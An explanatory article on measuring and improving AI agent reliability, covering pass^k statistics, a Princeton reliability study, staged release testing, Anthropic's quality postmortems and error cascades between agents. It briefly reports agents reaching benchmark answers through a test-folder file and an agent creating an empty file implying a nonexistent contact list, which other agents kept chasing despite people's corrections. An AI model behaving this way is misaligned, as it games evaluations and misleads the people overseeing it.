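An agent that passes a test once has shown only that it can produce the right result. Suppose the refund agent decides the case of the 32-day-old kettle correctly on half of its runs. A single test of that case is as likely to pass as to fail, so a retailer that releases the agent after one pass has learned very little about how reliably it decides the case.

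### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Researchers use two similar-looking measures for repeated attempts. pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, while pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k.

If an agent has a 0.9 chance of success on each of eight independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds (pass@8) is almost exactly 1, and the chance that all eight succeed (pass^8) is about 0.43. A high pass@k is useful when there is a way to identify a successful attempt, such as testing eight versions of a program and keeping one that passes. A refund agent pays out money on each attempt, so the retailer needs a high pass^k.

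Both measures are averages over a set of tasks, and two agents with the same average success rate can have very different scores.

| | Average success | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A succeeds on every task with probability 0.9 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| Agent B always solves nine tasks in ten and never the tenth | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The retailer should prefer agent B, even though agent A scores higher on pass@8. If agent B fails only on late returns of faulty goods, a line of code can send those cases to a supervisor and leave the rest to the agent. No such rule exists for agent A, because it may fail on any case.

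It takes many runs to distinguish an agent that always handles a case correctly from one that usually does. An agent that succeeds on 90% of runs will still get five out of five 59% of the time (0.9^5), so five clean runs are weak evidence that an agent will always succeed.

### What a clean test record can rule out

If an agent fails in a fraction f of cases, the chance that it passes n independent trials without a failure is (1 − f)^n. An agent with a 1% failure rate would therefore pass all 300 of 300 trials about 5% of the time (0.99^300). At the usual 95% confidence level, n trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 3/n, which is 1% for 300 trials.

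| Trials, all without failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% |

In the earlier example, the refund agent deleted a table of customer records in one case in 100,000. At 10,000 cases a day, that would happen every ten days on average. A test of 300 cases would have a 0.3% chance of revealing the fault. Ruling out more frequent faults would take about 300,000 trials without a failure, and the retailer would have to start again whenever it changed the model, the prompt or a tool.

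The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real traffic. Running each of ten test cases thirty times gives a good estimate of how the agent behaves on those cases, but little evidence of how it behaves on others.

Safety engineers in other fields have the same problem. According to Rabanser and colleagues, the US aviation regulator's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Confirming that rate by testing alone would take three billion hours without such an error. Nuclear regulators model thousands of ways a reactor could fail, so they do not depend on observing failures.

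It is simpler for the retailer to give the agent a credential that cannot delete tables. Tests are better suited to errors that are common and tolerable. For example, if the agent refunds the wrong amount in one case in 200, 3,000 trials will produce about 15 wrong refunds.

### The Princeton reliability study

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University measured several properties that an average success rate does not show. They divided reliability into four dimensions and scored each from 0 to 1.

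| Dimension | Question | Main formula |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent get the same result each time? | Average over tasks of (2p̂ − 1)² |
| Robustness | Does it cope with faults, new data formats and rewording? | Accuracy under the change ÷ normal accuracy, at most 1 |
| Predictability | Does its stated confidence match its results? | 1 − average of (c − y)² |
| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | 1 − probability of a violation × average severity |

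In the formulas, p̂ is the share of an agent's runs on a task that succeed, c is the stated confidence, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An agent that succeeds in all five of its runs, or in none, gets a consistency of 1 for that task. Four successes give 0.36, and three give 0.04. The full consistency score also depends on how much the agent's actions, their order, and the cost vary between runs.

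The study's February 2026 version covered 14 models. The final version, for the machine-learning conference ICML, covers 15, ranging from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents worked on 165 tasks from GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, file handling and several steps of reasoning. They also worked on 26 of the 50 tasks in the original τ-bench airline set, which simulates a customer-service desk. Other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24.

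Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature 0 where the model allowed it. The researchers then repeated the tasks with changes. GPT-4o reworded each request five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. The researchers also renamed data fields, altered date formats and made tool calls fail with a probability of 0.2. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o judged whether the agent had broken any rules.

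Accuracy rose much faster than reliability over the 24 months of model releases. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, shows that reliability improved moderately on the airline desk and barely at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. For all the models, pass^k was well below pass@k, so agents often failed at tasks they had completed on other runs. They tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to solve a task.

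The February version reported outcome consistency between 30% and 75%, but its formula was wrong. It scored a task zero whenever the five runs disagreed, so those figures were the share of tasks with five identical outcomes. With the corrected formula, the dashboard's scores range from 0.55 to 0.87. They still need careful reading. The least accurate agent completes 16.7% of its tasks but has an outcome consistency of 0.80, higher than ten of the others, because it fails so regularly. An agent that succeeded at random half the time is meant to score 0, but would average 0.2 over five runs.

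On the dashboard, 11 of the 15 agents kept at least 97% of their normal accuracy when faults were injected. But the test was gentler than its fault rate of 0.2 implies. In the researchers' pseudocode, the software that injects a fault then retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. All three retries fail for only about one fault in ten (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so the agent receives an error on about 2% of its calls.

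Rewording caused more trouble, with agents keeping between 76% and 96% of their accuracy. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on the airline desk, but several lost a lot on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a misreading does less damage at the airline desk because few actions are valid there, whereas on the open web a slightly different reading can start an entirely different search. The refund agent is more like the airline desk because it has only two tools.

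Newer models are better calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence is closer to their real success rate, but this doesn't make them good at identifying which of their answers are wrong. The most accurate agent on the dashboard completes 80% of its tasks and scores 0.81 for predictability. It would have scored 0.84 if it had stated 80% confidence every time. On a separate measure of how well an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures, where 0.5 is equal to chance, it scores 0.54 and the best agent scores 0.75. If a retailer told the most accurate agent to pass cases to a supervisor when unsure, the supervisor would receive an almost random selection.

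The predictability formula also rewards accuracy. An agent that always gives its average success rate as its confidence scores 0.75 if it is right half the time and 0.84 if it is right 80% of the time. The small gain in reliability may therefore partly double-count the gain in accuracy.

Recent models broke rules much less often than older ones. Across the agents on the dashboard, the share of tasks without a violation ranges from 67% to 99%. Every model's most common violation on the airline desk was a wrong charge or refund. This matters to the retailer because its agent deals almost entirely with charges and refunds.

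Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two sets of tasks are a narrow sample, that they tried only one harness on each, and that GPT-4o can misjudge a violation. They add that companies may get better accuracy at higher temperatures, where results vary more. They also found that agents could reach the GAIA answers through a file in the test folder or copies online, and they closed these routes before the final version. The dashboard's newest models date from April and May 2026, so it has no results for Claude Opus 5 or later models.

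In *New Paper*, a blog post about the February version, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan discuss how they might be wrong. If agents become accurate enough, it may not matter that their few failures are unpredictable. They think high-stakes autonomous work would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999%, and they doubt that language-model agents are on track to reach it. They concede that extending the trend in a straight line would give perfect reliability in three years, but they expect each tenfold cut in failures to be as hard as the last. Demonstrating 99.999% accuracy would also take those 300,000 trials without a failure.

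### A release, step by step

Rabanser and colleagues recommend that companies require minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from testing to production. If the retailer wanted to switch its refund agent to a new model, the agent would have to reach those scores with the new model before release.

Testing starts with regression tests, which repeat known cases after every change to check whether anything that used to work has broken. The retailer collects a few hundred real cases, removes customers' personal details, and includes every case that once went wrong, such as the $440 refund for a $40 kettle. It runs each case several times and sets the share of runs that must pass, for example 95%. For some errors, such as refunding a stranger's order, a single occurrence fails the test.

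Small declines are hard to detect this way. The retailer would need roughly 1,800 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the success rate from 90% to 87%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With a suite of 200 runs, it would usually miss the drop.

Each test should check what the agent did to the data. A message that reads "I've refunded your $40" may follow a refund of $440 or no refund, while two messages with different wording may both follow the correct one. τ-bench compares the final state of its database with the state that a correct run would have produced. The retailer could do the same:

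```
restore the test database
run the agent on "my kettle arrived cracked", order A-1001

pass if refunds == [("A-1001", "kettle", 40)]
    and no other record has changed
```

The last line catches side effects that nobody thought to look for. But the final state can be correct even when the agent has broken a rule. Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline agent that changes the right booking but skips the identity check because the caller offered a booking number. Checking the final state would also miss an agent that reads another customer's order, because reading doesn't change the database. The retailer therefore needs to check the list of tool calls as well. It also needs to check the expected results, since almost half of the original τ-bench airline tasks contained errors, and should store those results where the agent cannot read them.

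The retailer next uses fault injection, deliberately making tools fail. Rabanser and colleagues used seven kinds of fault, mostly timeouts, server errors and refusals because of too many requests, with a few incomplete, garbled or empty replies. In their pseudocode, a call that fails never takes effect. The retailer should also test what happens when the payment system issues the refund but the confirmation gets lost, because an agent that treats this as a failure may refund the customer twice.

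Recorded cases have fixed messages, but real customers answer questions, change their minds and argue. The retailer can have a second model play the customer, as τ-bench does, and give it a personality, a goal and a history. One simulated customer might write in fragments, while another might insist that the $100 limit doesn't apply to her. However, a simulated customer may forget a detail that a real one would know. Its wording may also change between runs, so some of the variation attributed to the agent may come from the simulated customer.

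In a shadow run, the new version receives copies of live requests while the old version keeps serving customers. This tests the new version on real requests, including ones that test authors would not have thought of. The harness lets the new version read orders but records its refund calls without executing them. The retailer should also give the new version a read-only credential, so that a bug in the harness cannot lead to real refunds. Staff then compare the two versions' decisions and investigate any differences.

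The comparison is fair only until the versions diverge. If the old version asked for a photograph of the kettle and the new one would have asked for the order number, the customer's reply doesn't answer the new version's question. The harness also has to make up a confirmation after a recorded refund call, and all the model's later output depends on that confirmation.

The retailer then sends a small share of real customers, called a canary group, to the new version. At 1% of 10,000 cases a day, the new version handles 100 cases, so a fault that affects one refund in 20 causes about five wrong refunds a day rather than 500. The retailer should assign versions by customer rather than by message, or a conversation may switch versions halfway through. If all goes well, it raises the share to 10%, then 50%, and waits at each stage, because some faults appear only after hours or days of use.

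Before the canary starts, the retailer should write down what will make it go back to the old version. A single refund to the wrong customer might be enough. For ordinary errors, it needs a numerical limit. Suppose the old version pays the wrong amount in one case in 200, and the limit is four wrong refunds in the first 200 cases. A new version that is no worse will reach that limit by chance about 2% of the time, while one that is four times worse will reach it only 57% of the time. Going back is easy, so a lower limit with more false alarms may be better.

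Rolling back a release means restoring the old model, prompt, tool descriptions and harness code together, since a prompt written for the new model may not suit the old one. A rollback does not recover refunds the agent has already paid.

### Faults that Anthropic's tests missed

In August and early September 2025, three infrastructure bugs made Claude's answers worse, although Anthropic already used many of these methods. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), it normally relied on benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and canary groups. Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first tell their reports from the usual variation in feedback, and it did not open an investigation until late that month.

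One bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests when it began on 5 August. A routine change to Anthropic's load balancing on 29 August made it more frequent, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. Around 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first, so some users got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

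A second bug, on servers that use Google's TPU chips, sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that did not belong in the answer. Thai or Chinese characters appeared in replies to English questions, and code contained obvious syntax errors. Anthropic introduced the bug on 25 August and reversed the change that caused it on 2 September.

The remaining bug affected the step in which software picks the next token. To save time, Anthropic's software used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and that method returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes. A workaround that Anthropic added in December 2024 for a different problem hid the bug until late August, when engineers fixed that problem and removed the workaround. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the bug appeared or disappeared depending on whether debugging tools were switched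 on.

Anthropic says that its evaluations did not capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. It also relied too heavily on noisy evaluations and had no clear way to connect complaints with particular changes. Its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations where the faults occurred. In a test of 1,000 requests, a fault that affects 0.8% of them appears in about eight, and ordinary variation can hide that. If the test requests aren't routed the same way as customers' requests, the fault may not appear at all. Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive evaluations, adding a test for unexpected characters, and promising to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

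Claude Code had another period of poor quality in spring 2026, this time because of changes to the harness. gu-log (2026) quotes the dates from Anthropic's postmortem. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, and reversed this on 7 April. On 26 March, it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions idle for more than an hour. Willison (2026) relates that a bug cleared it again on every later turn, so the agent seemed forgetful and repetitive. On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt to be brief, with at most 25 words between tool calls, according to devtake's *Anthropic admits three Claude Code bugs quietly tanked quality for six weeks*.

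These changes affected different users at different times, and Anthropic writes that neither its evaluations nor its staff's use of the product reproduced the problems at first. InfoQ (2026) reports that this was because staff were using different builds from the public, the clearing bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and the evaluations were too narrow to detect the 3% drop in quality that the brevity instruction caused. A test that starts a new session for each case could not have found the clearing bug, however often Anthropic ran it. Anthropic now plans to have more staff use the public builds, to run a wider set of evaluations for each model whenever the system prompt changes, and to release changes gradually, with a waiting period.

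Some of the best evidence came from a user outside the company, Stella Laurenzo, who had kept records of her sessions and could therefore compare Claude Code's behaviour over time. She analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude Code had shifted from reading code before changing it to editing straight away. InfoQ notes that the postmortem does not confirm all her claims but that the symptoms match closely.

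The spring faults did not affect Anthropic's API, according to gu-log, so a retailer that called the model from its own harness would have avoided them. The August 2025 faults did affect the API, and pinning the model version would not have helped, because the model had not changed. The retailer's remaining defence is to run some of its regression cases every day, even when it has changed nothing. Fifty cases a day would be unlikely to reveal a fault that affects 0.8% of requests, but they might well reveal one that affects 16%.

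## How one error spreads through later steps and other agents

If a task takes n steps, all of which must succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability p^n. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right would complete 90% of ten-step tasks but only 37% of hundred-step tasks. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) gives a success rate of 0.004% for 1,000 steps and uses the calculation to argue for running each step several times and taking a vote. The researchers work for Lyzr, which sells agent software.

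In this model, small gains in accuracy per step let an agent get through many more steps. At 99% accuracy per step, an agent has an even chance of getting through 69 steps, and at 99.9% that rises to 693. The refund agent needs only three passes to deal with a cracked kettle, so compounding hardly affects it. A coding agent that makes hundreds of tool calls in one turn is much more exposed.

### What the formula leaves out

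Agents can notice and repair mistakes. A coding agent often runs its tests, reads the failure and fixes the line it just broke. Suppose each step has a 1% chance of introducing an error, and each step taken while an error is present has some chance of removing it. The table shows the chance that no error is present after 100 steps.

| Chance of repair at each step | Chance of a correct state after 100 steps |
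|---|---|
| 0% | 37% |
| 1% | 57% |
| 5% | 83% |
| 20% | 95% |

When an agent can repair its errors, its success rate levels off instead of falling towards zero. If e is the chance of a new error at each step and r is the chance of repairing an existing one, the share of runs in a wrong state settles at e / (e + r), however long the runs last. But repair only works before the agent acts on the error. If it has already refunded $440 for a $40 kettle, correcting the price won't recover the money.

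The formula also assumes that errors are independent and equally likely on every task. If half of an agent's tasks are easy, with an error rate of 0.1% per step, and half are hard, with a rate of 1.9%, the average is still 1%. But the agent completes 53% of hundred-step tasks rather than 37%, because the errors are concentrated in tasks that would have failed anyway.

Steps differ in importance too. If the refund agent misreads the customer's first name, she gets a slightly embarrassing email. If it misreads the price, every later step that uses the price is wrong.

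### Task length and the constant failure rate

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, tested a version of the formula on real tasks in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He used data from METR, a research organisation that times skilled people on software and research tasks and then records how often agents complete the same tasks. Ord found that the results fitted a constant chance of failure for each minute that a person would need. If an agent completes half of the tasks that take a person h minutes, its success rate on tasks of t minutes is then

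S(t) = 2^(−t/h).

An agent with a half-life of 60 minutes would complete 80% of tasks that take a person 19 minutes, but it would reach 99% only on tasks that take a person less than a minute. Ord suggested that success rates fall with task length because longer tasks contain more subtasks, and failing any one of them fails the whole task. He left open whether the pattern would hold for other sets of tasks. He also noticed that people's success rates fell more slowly with length than the formula predicts, perhaps because people are better at correcting earlier mistakes.

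METR's later results fit the formula less well. In November 2025 it estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of the tasks that take a person 4 hours 49 minutes, and 80% of those that take 27 minutes. With a constant failure rate, the 80% mark would have been at about 93 minutes, so the model failed more short tasks than expected from its results on long ones. The risk per minute may fall once an agent is well into a task, or the tasks may differ, with some short ones requiring something the model can't do and some long ones being routine. The estimates are also rough. METR's range for the 50% figure ran from under two hours to over twenty, and the gap between the two marks depends partly on the shape of the curve METR fits to its data.

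So the exponential formula is a reasonable first guess but a poor basis for a precise forecast. A retailer that wants to know how often its agent completes forty-step cases should measure that rate directly.

### How an error survives inside one agent

Once a wrong price is in the record of a run, nothing distinguishes it from a price that came from the database. An invented fact can pass through later modules and tools without triggering any error signal, as Vinay (2025) points out in *Failure Modes in LLM Systems*, a taxonomy of fifteen failure types. Models also rarely express doubt, and people and validating software may skip a check because the text sounds certain.

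A model's own earlier mistakes can also make new ones more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) isolated this effect with a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. The researchers gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers. At each turn, the model received some of the words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. Accuracy per turn still fell as the run went on. To test whether length alone was responsible, the researchers edited the history to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. At the same length, models made more mistakes when the history contained more mistakes. Larger models had the same weakness, but models that reasoned before answering largely avoided it.

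This falling accuracy doesn't necessarily contradict the METR figures, which are compatible with a risk that declines during a task. METR compares different tasks, while Sinha and colleagues followed one repetitive task from start to finish. Their finding suggests that an agent is less likely to recover after a first error and more likely to make others. It doesn't change the chance of that first error, which is all that p^n depends on.

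A flawed plan does more damage than a flawed step. Suppose the refund agent's plan begins with "customer is returning the whole order", when only the kettle is cracked. The agent then requests a return label for the kettle and the coffee machine, calculates a refund of $440 and drafts a message confirming both returns. Each step is correct given the plan, so checking the steps individually doesn't catch the error. Some designs protect against prompt injection by setting the plan before the agent reads outside data, but this makes a flawed plan harder to correct because new information cannot add a corrective step. Plans can also fail by never finishing. Vinay describes agents that skip steps or repeat them indefinitely, and the first visible sign may be a timeout.

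Some agents save notes for later runs, so an error in one run can affect later ones. The refund agent might save "faulty kettles qualify for a refund at any age" after a supervisor made one exception. If one run in 1,000 saves a false note and 20 later runs read each note, about 2% of runs will start with false information.

Reid and colleagues describe a case from mid-2025 in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet found no list, but created an empty file whose name suggested it was one. Other agents then treated the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them there was nothing to find.

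Retries can spread a fault even when the model has made no mistake. Suppose the payment system is slow. The software library that contacts it tries each request three times, the harness runs a failed tool call three times, and the model reissues the call after each reported failure, up to three attempts in all. One refund can then generate 27 requests. A hundred agents doing this would send 2,700 requests to a system that was already slow with 100.

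Some of the requests that seemed to fail may also have gone through. The policy check described earlier allows one refund per order, but it runs only when the model issues a call. If the library then retries the payment request automatically, the check does not run on the retry.

### Failures between agents

Companies split work between agents because different departments automate their own jobs, and because several narrow agents may be easier to build than one broad one. Each handoff leaves out some of the previous agent's context.

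*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents MAST, the best-known catalogue of failures in these systems. MAST sorts 14 failure modes into three groups. The accompanying dataset contains more than 1,600 annotated traces (records of runs) from seven multi-agent frameworks, including AutoGen and ChatDev.

| Group | Examples of failure modes |
|---|---|
| System design | An agent ignores the task specification, repeats steps or loses the conversation history |
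| Misalignment between agents | An agent withholds information, doesn't ask for clarification, or acts against its own stated reasoning |
| Task verification | The system stops too early, or checks the result badly or not at all |

Reid and colleagues report that about one failure in three belonged to the middle group. Human annotators agreed closely on the categories (Cohen's kappa was 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement), but they read only a small share of the traces, and a model labelled the rest. MAST also counts kinds of failure and does not trace individual errors from agent to agent, so it cannot show how often errors spread.

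A handoff can fail even if everything in it is true. In a hypothetical example from Reid and colleagues, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes on an accurate request but omits the departure airport and cabin class. The booking agent makes the usually correct assumption that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city.

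### Whether later agents repair errors or pass them on

*From Spark to Fire* (2026) measured how far a false claim spreads through a system of agents. The researchers planted the claim in the first agent's instructions and tracked the share of agents that adopted it. In frameworks that arrange agents in a chain, such as MetaGPT, the claim advanced one agent at a time. Their model also covers agents that receive messages from several others. In its simplest form, if m neighbours pass on the claim and each message has a probability q of making the agent adopt it, the agent adopts it with probability 1 − (1 − q)^m. When q is 0.3, the probability of adoption is 30% with one neighbour and 66% with three, even though three agents repeating one source provide no more evidence than one.

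An agent has strong reason to accept a claim in its instructions, so this test shows how errors spread after a first agent has accepted them. It provides little evidence of how often a first agent accepts ordinary mistakes.

Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, measured both how errors spread between agents and how they were repaired. A planner proposed an answer to a multiple-choice question, an executor saw the proposal and gave its own answer, and a critic gave the final answer. Barrak tested eight arrangements of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 673 questions covering programming, logic and general exams. The planner's error rate ranged from 0.8%, for Gemini on programming, to 40.5%, for GPT-4o on the exam questions. Barrak concluded that the planner's error rate was the strongest predictor of failure.

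That conclusion depends partly on how Barrak attributed errors. When all three agents got a question wrong, Barrak attributed the error to the planner because it went first. Some of those questions were probably too hard for the models, whatever order they ran in.

On the exam questions in Barrak's study, GPT-4o produced a wrong plan in 213 of 526 cases, but the pipelines that began with GPT-4o ended with only 84 wrong answers. At least 129 of the wrong plans, or 61%, therefore led to a right answer. Later agents also changed correct answers to wrong ones, but in fewer than 2% of cases. Reid and colleagues cite the study as evidence that later agents correct only a small fraction of earlier errors, but the published repair rates of 1.3% to 10.0% appear to be shares of all cases, including those with nothing to repair.

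Errors were unusually easy to repair in this test because every agent received the original question and could work out the answer for itself. An accounts agent that receives only the figure "$440" can't do that. A retailer can learn from Barrak's data that a later agent needs access to the original evidence to catch an earlier agent's mistake.

In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) also found more repair than amplification. They ran 500 chains in which two or three models in turn wrote and revised a text on a topic such as photosynthesis or black holes. Each model received the original prompt and all the earlier versions. They split every version into single factual claims and scored each by how poorly reference facts and a judging model supported it. In chains of three, this hallucination score fell from 0.422 to 0.272. Between one version and the next,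 35.2% of the claims they tracked were corrected, 19.4% were weakened and 7.3% became worse.

The order of the models explains part of that fall. The averages imply that GPT-5.3 always wrote first in the main test and LLaMA-3-70B always came third, so the last version may have scored better because LLaMA scores better. In a separate comparison that changed the order, GPT-5.3 scored about 0.33 when it came last and 0.42 when it came first, so revision does seem to help, though by less than the main result suggests.

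Factual accuracy also fell from 0.789 to 0.769 after revision, and 11.4% of claims disappeared between versions. Cutting doubtful claims can improve a text's hallucination score even if some of those claims were true. The paper announces tests with deliberately inserted errors, which would be closer to the refund agent's problem, but gives no results for them. None of these models acted on a claim by paying a refund or changing a record.

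### The seventeen-fold figure

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team across six sets of tasks and up to nine models, for a total of 260 combinations. It kept the tools, prompts and total computing budget the same. Teams of independent agents, whose outputs a program joined without comparing them, amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for teams under a coordinating agent.

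These figures are estimates, based on the text in each run, of the extra work that coordination failures caused. They do not mean that independent teams got 17 times as many tasks wrong, which would have been impossible on most of the tasks. On the office tasks, for example, a single agent failed 37% of the time, so a team that failed every task would have failed only 2.7 times as often.

Kim and colleagues put the amplification factor for task failures at about 1.1 to 1.3. The failure rates below, averaged over models, are calculated from the success rates they report for four of the task sets.

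| Tasks | Single agent | Independent team | Team with a coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 65% | 45% | 37% |
| Web research | 68% | 79% | 68% |
| Office tasks | 37% | 44% | 38% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 43% | 83% | 72% |

The coordinator helped in all four, which fits the explanation that it catches errors before they reach the final output. The independent teams did better on a set of command-line tasks, but each combination attempted only 20 of them.

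Results depended more on the task than on how the team was organized. Financial analysis splits into parts, such as regulatory filings and news, that several agents can research at once. In Minecraft, a single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the item in three turns. A team gave one agent the recipe and another the inventory, although both jobs were unnecessary, and used much of its budget on messages. Every team had the same total budget as the single agent, so some of the losses in the table reflect less work per agent rather than errors that spread. Handling one customer's refund is more like the Minecraft task than the financial one, because each step needs the result of the previous step.

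### Conditions that make a cascade more likely

OWASP, a software-security organisation, lists cascading failures among the main risks of agents. In their August 2026 framework, Reid and colleagues name three conditions that make these failures more likely but do not measure how much each contributes.

Errors are more likely when agents pass free text to one another. "Customer wants her money back for the order with the kettle" could mean $40 or $440. A form with separate fields for the order, the item and the amount requires the sending agent to be specific, and anything it omits shows up as an empty field. The form alone doesn't catch a wrong amount, however.

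Errors can also spread when every agent runs on the same model, because copies of a model tend to share blind spots. If an unusual order layout leads the refund agent to misread a price, a reviewing agent on the same model may misread it too. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) treats this "monoculture collapse" as a distinct type of failure. Different models also make some of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which covered more than 350 models, found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

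Barrak's results show how hard it is to isolate the benefit of mixing models. On the exam questions, a pipeline that used GPT-4o in all three roles got 77% right, and replacing the executor with Claude and the critic with Gemini raised this to 91%. But Gemini alone scored 92%, so the gain may have come from adding a stronger model rather than from mixing models. In the AI Village, the invented list spread even though the agents ran on models from different companies.

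The remaining condition is that no agent compares the final result with the customer's original request. Each agent may correctly check the part it received. The refund agent confirms that the payment went through, and the accounts agent confirms that its entry matches the payment, but neither rereads the customer's message about a cracked kettle.

### One misread order through four agents

Suppose the retailer divides the work between four agents. An intake agent reads the customer's message and order, then writes a short summary. A refund agent acts on the summary. An accounts agent records the loss against a product, and a claims agent bills manufacturers weekly for faulty goods.

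The customer with order A-2002 bought a $40 kettle and a $60 toaster, and the kettle arrived cracked. The intake agent mistakes the order total for the price of the kettle and writes "cracked kettle, $100".

| Agent | What it does with the error | Where the error could be caught |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | Writes $100 as the price of the kettle | The order record lists the kettle at $40 |
| Refund | Pays $100 and tells the customer | The agent could look up the item's price itself, or the policy check could cap the refund at that price |
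| Accounts | Records a $100 loss on one kettle | The price list shows that the retailer has never sold this kettle for $100 |
| Claims | Bills the manufacturer $100 | The retailer's purchase invoice shows what it paid for the kettle |

Neither the retailer's existing policy check nor the payment system stops the refund, because $100 is within the limit and is what the customer paid.

Correcting the summary before the refund would take one more lookup. Once the claims agent has run, the retailer has overpaid a customer by $60 and must correct its accounts and withdraw a bill it sent to a supplier. If the accounts agent has also saved "kettle: $100" as a note for later runs, other customers' refunds may be wrong too.

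An employee who investigates will find the same $100 in the summary, the payment, the accounts and the bill. The last three figures came from the summary, so the fact that they match doesn't confirm the amount. To find the mistake, the employee has to open the order record, which has always listed the kettle at $40.

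## Containing errors and undoing their effects

The $100 price for a $40 kettle reached the manufacturer's bill because nothing compared the intake agent's summary with the order before the next agent used it. A company can add such comparisons, limit how long an agent continues after a mistake, and prepare ways to reverse what it has done.

### Checks between steps

A schema is a machine-readable description of the fields a message must contain and the values each field may hold. If the intake agent's summary must follow a schema, the harness can reject a summary that names no item, but it will still accept "kettle, $100" for a kettle that cost $40. To catch that error, code has to look up the price in the order database and send the summary back if the two don't match. The order record is a useful check because the agent did not write it.

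After an action, code can check the resulting state, for example by reading the payment system and confirming that it holds exactly one refund for the kettle, of $40. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, warn against checking only whether a record exists. In one of their simulated tasks, an agent records an invoice, and a fault can create the record but leave out required details. Their check therefore also compares the invoice number and amount. It can return "unknown" too, because many systems take time to show a change, and treating the delay as a failure would trigger a second attempt. Engineers have to write a separate check for each task.

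Checks matter most in long runs. If a check after each step catches and corrects 80% of an agent's errors, an error rate of 1% per step falls to 0.2%, and the chance of completing 100 steps without an error rises from 37% to 82% (0.998^100). This assumes that errors are independent, that each check finishes before another step uses the result, that every correction is right, and that the check never introduces an error into a correct step. If it did so in 0.5% of correct steps, the success rate would be about 50%. A check that catches 80% of errors overall might also miss every error of one kind, such as misread prices, while catching every badly formatted date.

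*Agentic Transaction* (2026) builds checks of this kind into agents that work with data. The agent works in cycles of exploring, executing and validating, and accepts a cycle's result only if it passes validation. If it fails, the agent retries with the feedback, up to a set number of times. Part of the validation relies on a model's confidence and a model's review of the work, which are weaker evidence than an order record.

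### Repetition and voting

Some decisions can't be checked against a record, such as whether a customer's message describes a fault or a change of mind. The retailer could run the model three times and take the majority answer. If each run is wrong 10% of the time and the errors are independent, at least two of the three are wrong with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. If the same confusing messages mislead all three runs, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, the same as a single run. The harness should count the votes before it acts, because if each run issued the refund itself, the customer would be paid three times.

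Voting works best on small steps with one right answer. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. The paper's system, MAKER, used separate calls to GPT-4.1 mini for each move, and each call received only the strategy, the previous move and the positions of the disks. MAKER collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other, then made that move, and it got every move right.

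If the model is right with probability p and there is only one likely wrong answer, the right answer is first to a lead of k votes with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k).

At an error rate of 1% per answer, raising the required lead from three votes to four would increase the chance of finishing all the moves without an error from 34% to 99%, as long as the errors are independent.

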